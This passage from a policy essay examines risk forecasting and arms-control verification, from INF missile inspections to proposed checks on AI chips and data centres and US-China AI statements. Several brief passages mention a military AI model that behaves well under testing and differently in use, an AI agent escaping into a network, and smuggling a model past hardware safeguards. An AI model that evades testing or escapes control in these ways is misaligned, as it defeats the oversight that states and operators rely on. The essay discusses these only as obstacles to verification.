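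Adding people with different sources would help a group forecast more than adding people with the same sources. A retired missile officer, a network engineer and a Chinese historian may each be less accurate than a superforecaster, but they are less likely to make the same errors.

### How to report an estimate

Some experts prefer words such as "a real possibility" because numbers can suggest more certainty than the experts have. But readers in a 2018 survey cited by Williams and colleagues took that phrase to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) analysed 888,328 forecasts of political events and found that rounding the numbers into the categories such phrases imply made the forecasts consistently less accurate. An analyst can avoid both problems by giving a number with a range around it, as the Carnegie Endowment researchers recommend when they urge forecasters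 to emphasise their uncertainty.

The range should allow for secrets that would change everyone's estimate, and the analyst should say how likely each part of the range is. Suppose the chance of war over 20 years is 10% if a hidden vulnerability exists and 0.1% if it does not, and the two cases are equally likely. The overall chance is then about 5%. An analyst who chose 1% as a middle value, because it is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher, would understate the risk by a factor of five.

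Readers also need to know the assumptions behind an estimate. The National Academies committee wants risk analysts to state a time horizon, show how events depend on one another, and let others inspect their work. An analyst of nuclear risk might state that the estimate assumes no country can find most of a rival's submarines. A reader who knows otherwise could then correct the estimate.

An estimate is more useful with a list of events that would change it, and Williams and colleagues asked for one. The table shows how many times higher the median participant's forecast of catastrophe by 2045 would be if a given event happened before 2030.

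| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 4 | 6.7 |
| Fighting between Russia and the United States with over 500 deaths in a year | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Missile submarines become more detectable | 1 | 1 |

The median expert gave an invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25% chance. An expert who held all the median views would raise the 5% forecast after an invasion, and so should lower it to about 2.8% if none has happened by 2030.

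Nearly all these events would be widely reported. For secret capabilities, an analyst has to choose indirect signs in advance, such as a state keeping more of its missile submarines at sea or suddenly replacing its command network. Either could have an innocent explanation, so the analyst should also record beforehand how often they would expect the sign to appear if the capability did not exist.

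## The record of disclosure and verification between states

Forecasters cannot correct for a secret that none of them knows, but the state that holds it can disclose it. Rival states have sometimes disclosed military secrets under treaties that let foreign inspectors count missiles and look inside their canisters. They have disclosed much less about cyber tools and military AI, and most of those disclosures so far have been statements that no rival can check. Some of this difference is political, and much of the rest comes from the technology itself.

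### Why states rarely let rivals inspect them

Two states that arm against each other often end up poorer and no safer, so both would gain from a deal to stop, but they seldom make one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, cannot fully account for this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival look everywhere. However, an inspector who can find a hidden weapon can also learn how best to attack the base, which gives states a reason to refuse that access.

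Coe and Vaynman built a model in which one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. A deal has to meet two conditions. The first is that monitoring deters cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds before the next round of bargaining, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves by avoiding arming and war, G is what a cheating state gains from success compared with being punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight the states give to the next round compared with this one. The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose, since the rewards end if monitors catch it or its new weapon becomes known, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

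Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 2, G is 5, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. Monitors then need to catch at least 31% of unfinished attempts if a secret programme has a 20% chance of succeeding in each round, and at least 91% if the chance is 40%. A technology that a state can develop quickly, such as software, therefore needs much closer monitoring.

The second condition sets an upper limit on monitoring. If inspections reveal too much, the monitoring state will do better by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the deal. If monitors need a 31% detection rate, an agreement is possible when the inspected state can safely allow up to 50%, but not when it can safely allow only 20%, even though both sides would like one. This limit does not apply when a state can monitor its rival with satellites or spies, because the deal then exposes nothing new.

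Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of a missing middle. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to want access, since that office had also hidden the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, which gave him good reason to refuse. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

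Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt. Suppose an analyst began with a 50% probability that Iraq had banned weapons, and thought that if it had them, it would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. If Iraq without weapons would obstruct inspectors only 10% of the time, obstruction should raise the probability of weapons to 90%. If Iraq without weapons would obstruct them 80% of the time because it feared a coup, the probability should rise only to 53%.

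Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years and usually happened in the open. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain resisted such inspections partly because its military stocks were dangerously low. If France had seen what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

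The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached agreements in 1972 through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept the same terms. The two sides settled on narrower inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

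In these cases, governments worried about what inspectors would see, and the worry often shaped what they signed, but the cases do not establish how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though some of that arming would probably have happened even if inspections had been harmless.

### Where cyber tools and military AI fit

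The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later compared 24 weapons technologies. They asked how easily an observer can tell military uses of each technology from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, they are likely to learn about things other than what they came to inspect.

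| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles after 1970: several treaties | Warships and artillery: treaties with outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Coe and Vaynman's account of SALT I emphasises better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe found that these contributed little to American analysts' ability to tell Soviet military missiles from space rockets. The analysts relied on visible differences. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Satellites still helped each side check the other's compliance, so both explanations may be partly right. But if the silos were much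 of the reason for success, better sensors alone may help AI verification less than optimists hope.

Vaynman and Volpe class cyber weapons as both hard to distinguish from civilian tools and hard to inspect without exposing other secrets. A company testing its own security and a military unit preparing an attack may use the same programs, and an inspector who examined a country's networks would see far more than its weapons. A government also could not easily prove to a rival that it held fewer than 50 zero-days without making the ones it held useless.

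Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the same place on both scales. This seems right for AI as a whole, but some military uses are much narrower. A program that looks for missile launches has few users and few civilian counterparts, so on the second scale it is closer to nuclear material than to drones. But inspectors would have to enter a nuclear warning centre to check it, and there they would learn more than almost anywhere else about how to disable the host's deterrent.

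### What inspectors could measure on a missile

The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. It did not cover the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres and travelled in a sealed canister on a mobile launcher. The Soviet Union planned to move SS-25s into former SS-20 bases. American negotiators feared that some of the canisters would contain SS-20s.

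The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Warheads emit neutrons that can pass through a missile's canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union used this difference to tell the missiles apart. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base of each type and took benchmark readings, which its Soviet escorts confirmed. On later inspections, the team measured each canister from the outside. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted. If not, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, regardless of the readings.

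The procedure met both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions. The Soviet Union could not easily hide the extra neutrons, and the Americans learned how many warheads were inside without seeing their design. Soviet escorts watched every measurement and kept the same data, so neither side had to rely on the other's account of the result. Sandia Lab News reports that Sandia designed the first detectors and that inspectors later used them under the START and New START treaties to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were not nuclear.

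Inspectors have no physical measurement for AI comparable to a neutron reading. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that earlier treaties relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards. A military model and a civilian one can run on the same chips in the same building. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

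Testing the model would give inspectors only limited assurance. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the difficulty to malware that stays quiet while investigators are watching and acts once it reaches a real target. Even if the model behaved the same way in testing and in use, the inspected state could replace it after the inspectors left. That might take minutes, whereas replacing an SS-25 with an SS-20 meant moving a large missile in view of satellites. A digital fingerprint can prove that two files are identical, but inspectors would still need to know which file the military's computers were running.

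### What AI verification research offers

Because the models are so hard to inspect, most proposals for verification (checking that another party is doing what it has declared or agreed) focus on the computers that train them. Large data centres need a great deal of power and cooling, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes agreements that set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which the parties would have to verify how each used its chips.

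A threshold on training computation would catch large projects more reliably than small ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is 10²⁷ operations and that one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 116 days, while 1,000 chips would need almost 32 years. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of noticing an attempt to train a giant general-purpose model. They would learn little about a program that sorts radar signals or picks targets, which a military could train on a few hundred chips. Several of the pathways to nuclear war that worry outside analysts depend on these smaller programs.

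*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as ready for use, though it takes a lot of staff and cannot run continuously. The review also cites earlier work that proposed a stricter standard, combining short-notice visits, hardware checks and continuous monitoring for deception, but called it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting each AI chip with a second, tamper-resistant processor that could eventually prove how the chip's owner had used it. Rival states would have to trust that processor, but each would suspect the other of building in a secret flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each make a processor for the device, which would shut down if the two processors disagreed. They also want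 inspectors to take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000.

The chance that such a sample catches at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share sampled and n is the number of compromised devices. The chance of discovery would be 63% if a state slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, about 10% with 100, and 0.1% with one. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that someone smuggling a powerful model out of the system might need to compromise only one device.

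Cryptographers hope that zero-knowledge proofs will let a developer show that a training run followed the rules without revealing its methods. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that earlier systems of this type did not hide a model's architecture, which companies often guard closely. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, particularly to a rival that analyses the reports with AI. No one has yet shown that a monitoring system can keep such information from a determined state.

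Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which makes its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. A similar dispute arose in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Scientific instruments could not determine how much doubt was acceptable. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

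An agreement that works at first may later stop working. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause and finds that growing computing power shortens the time a cheat needs to catch up with the most advanced AI that existed when the pause began. Suppose computing power doubles every year, and a secret project started at the beginning of the pause would need twelve months to catch up. A project started two years later would need three. If the other side takes four months to detect cheating and respond, the agreement would be safe at the start but not after two years.

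States might do better to restrict how they use a technology than whether they possess it, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest for the technologies they find hardest to control by agreement. For example, two rivals could promise not to break into each other's nuclear command and control. Neither would have to count the other's exploits, and a state that found an intruder would know that someone had broken the promise, though it might not know who. Intrusions that Gartzke and Lindsay consider most dangerous, those the target fails to detect, would remain hidden.

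### Britain's account of its cyber force

Without treaties, some governments have tried telling other states how they behave. The National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) sets out the principles that British operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. It also explains that ministers approve operations, a commissioner reviews the use of legal powers, and a parliamentary committee provides oversight.

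The force generally refuses to confirm individual operations because confirmation would help adversaries defend themselves and uncertainty is part of the intended effect. Sometimes it does not want a target to realise that a cyber operation is causing its problems. Most of the detailed framework remains secret. The force also admits that it is often hard to tell whether an operation achieved its purpose, so even the supervisors may have limited evidence of success.

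Three years later, researchers could still check very little of this. MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, a collection that the National Cyber Force paid for, write that anyone studying the subject faces "an almost complete lack of primary evidence" about British operations. The 2023 account did give researchers principles to debate. One chapter discusses whether these put Britain at a disadvantage, and in another a serving official suggests reconsidering some of them for the 2030s. If the government drops a principle, outsiders will at least be able to see that its stated policy has changed.

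A foreign government has a harder task because, if its computers fail, it may not know whether anyone attacked them, let alone whether the attacker was British and had calibrated the damage. Parts of the account could also alarm a nuclear-armed government. The force describes weakening an adversary's confidence in its own data, which could be disastrous if the target were a missile-warning centre, though it might be sensible against a criminal gang. The force says its planners consider escalation, but it does not publicly rule out any type of target.

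### Reviews by people with clearances

A government can also have its nuclear systems checked without telling its rivals what the reviewers find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes fail-safe reviews as independent, periodic studies of how a country's nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Reviewers with security clearances can examine the command network, which an outside analyst can only guess at.

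The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, wants every nuclear-armed state to hold such reviews and to include AI in them. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved much as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. Both assumptions may be false for AI. Reviewers would also have to examine intelligence and planning software as well as the launch system.

Outsiders can learn that a review took place, who led it and perhaps whether Congress funded the repairs. The American findings are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many problems the reviewers found. This secrecy matters less than it would for a treaty, because the repairs make an accident less likely whether or not a rival hears about them, but they do not make the rival less suspicious. A state could offer some reassurance by publishing the questions its reviewers asked, which would reveal much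 less than the answers.

### American and Chinese statements

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, behind closed doors. Their public accounts had little in common. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology, while Beijing complained about American restrictions.

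Six months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House and Chinese accounts of the meeting both included this position, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

The next concrete step came in September 2026, after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held twelve hours of talks in New York. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* quotes Bessent as saying the two countries had formalised regular AI dialogues and wanted to open an "incident line". On 10 November he still described the line as something they had agreed to establish, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

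President Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", November 2026). Neither government included this in a written statement. In China's broader account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, "The AI arms race has a new front", December 2026).

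| Step | What outsiders can check | What the other government can check |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Both governments' published accounts | Little beyond what its spies find |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Whether meetings take place | What officials say in them |
| Incident line, September 2026 | Whether the governments say it is open | Whether anyone answers, and some of what they report |
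| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Only Bessent's description | Little beyond what its spies find |

The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings or advice that lead to it. A president with five minutes to respond to a false alarm from an AI system would still be in control under the statement. Neither side could easily tell from the other's missile tests whether it was keeping the promise, as the Americans found with Perimeter.

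If China would have made the promise whatever its systems were like, American analysts can learn nothing about those systems from it. The promise may still influence behaviour. An official who opposes automation can quote it in an internal argument. Either government would also find it awkward to threaten an automatic launch, because such a threat is useful only if the rival hears it. The 2026 version is weaker in both respects, since officials have no agreed text to quote. It also covers far more decisions, and "involved" could describe a commander who studies a target for an hour or one who approves 50 in a minute.

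The incident line is easier to evaluate. Each side can call it to check whether a competent person answers. The receiving side could also check some of the messages. If American officials warned that an AI agent had escaped into a particular Chinese network, engineers there could look for it. But if they said that malware in a Chinese missile-warning system was only meant for spying, China would have no quick way to verify the claim. So far the plans seem closer to the first case. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent mentions uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers, but not errors by either country's armed forces.

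A line of this kind also depends on somebody realising that an incident has occurred. In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false AI-assisted report. They believed the report, so they had no reason to call Beijing about an error. China could have called them if it had seen the American aircraft coming. A denial of the report would have proved nothing, but it might have persuaded someone to read the intelligence again.

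### Whether disclosure can do harm

A government can mislead its rivals by choosing what to disclose. It might describe a cautious old warning system and leave out the new one. INF inspectors partly avoided this problem because they, rather than their hosts, chose which canister to open. A state that let its rival choose which data centre to visit or which safety test to repeat would be more believable than one that chose what to report. Independent experts can also help, as the panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice research did, but they need access to the evidence.

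Honest disclosure can also be unsettling. If Britain had opened its arsenals to inspection in the 1930s, France might have felt less safe after seeing them. An American admission that intruders could disable part of the nuclear command network might frighten allies and tempt enemies. The best response is to fix the weakness before disclosing it, although this does little for stability during the repairs.

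*Licence to Operate*, an essay by Riam Kim-Mcleod for the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that openness about cyber operations could give opponents an advantage or tie a government to red lines. Kim-Mcleod replies that a government can be transparent without disclosing every operation, through a continuing public conversation about how the country uses these tools. That is a good answer for voters and allies, who mainly want to know that somebody is in charge, but a weaker one for a rival, which wants to know what is inside its own networks.

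*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that its proposals for catching cheats can also help them. Daley proposes giving the sensitive tests to a panel that both sides trust, which would publish its conclusions and their uncertainty while protecting the methods. Coe and Vaynman are cautious about such third parties. The CIA infiltrated the UN inspectors that Iraq was supposed to be able to trust.

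Disclosure might also speed up a race, since in some models close rivals cut safety when they learn how close they are. Daley raises the related problem that a state has no reason to warn anyone about its progress in AI if it expects a small lead to become permanent. Both objections are about revealing how far a programme has got, but governments can share other things. Bessent said that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A state can explain how it tests a missile-warning program without revealing the results, and its rival would then know what a careful developer ought to have checked.
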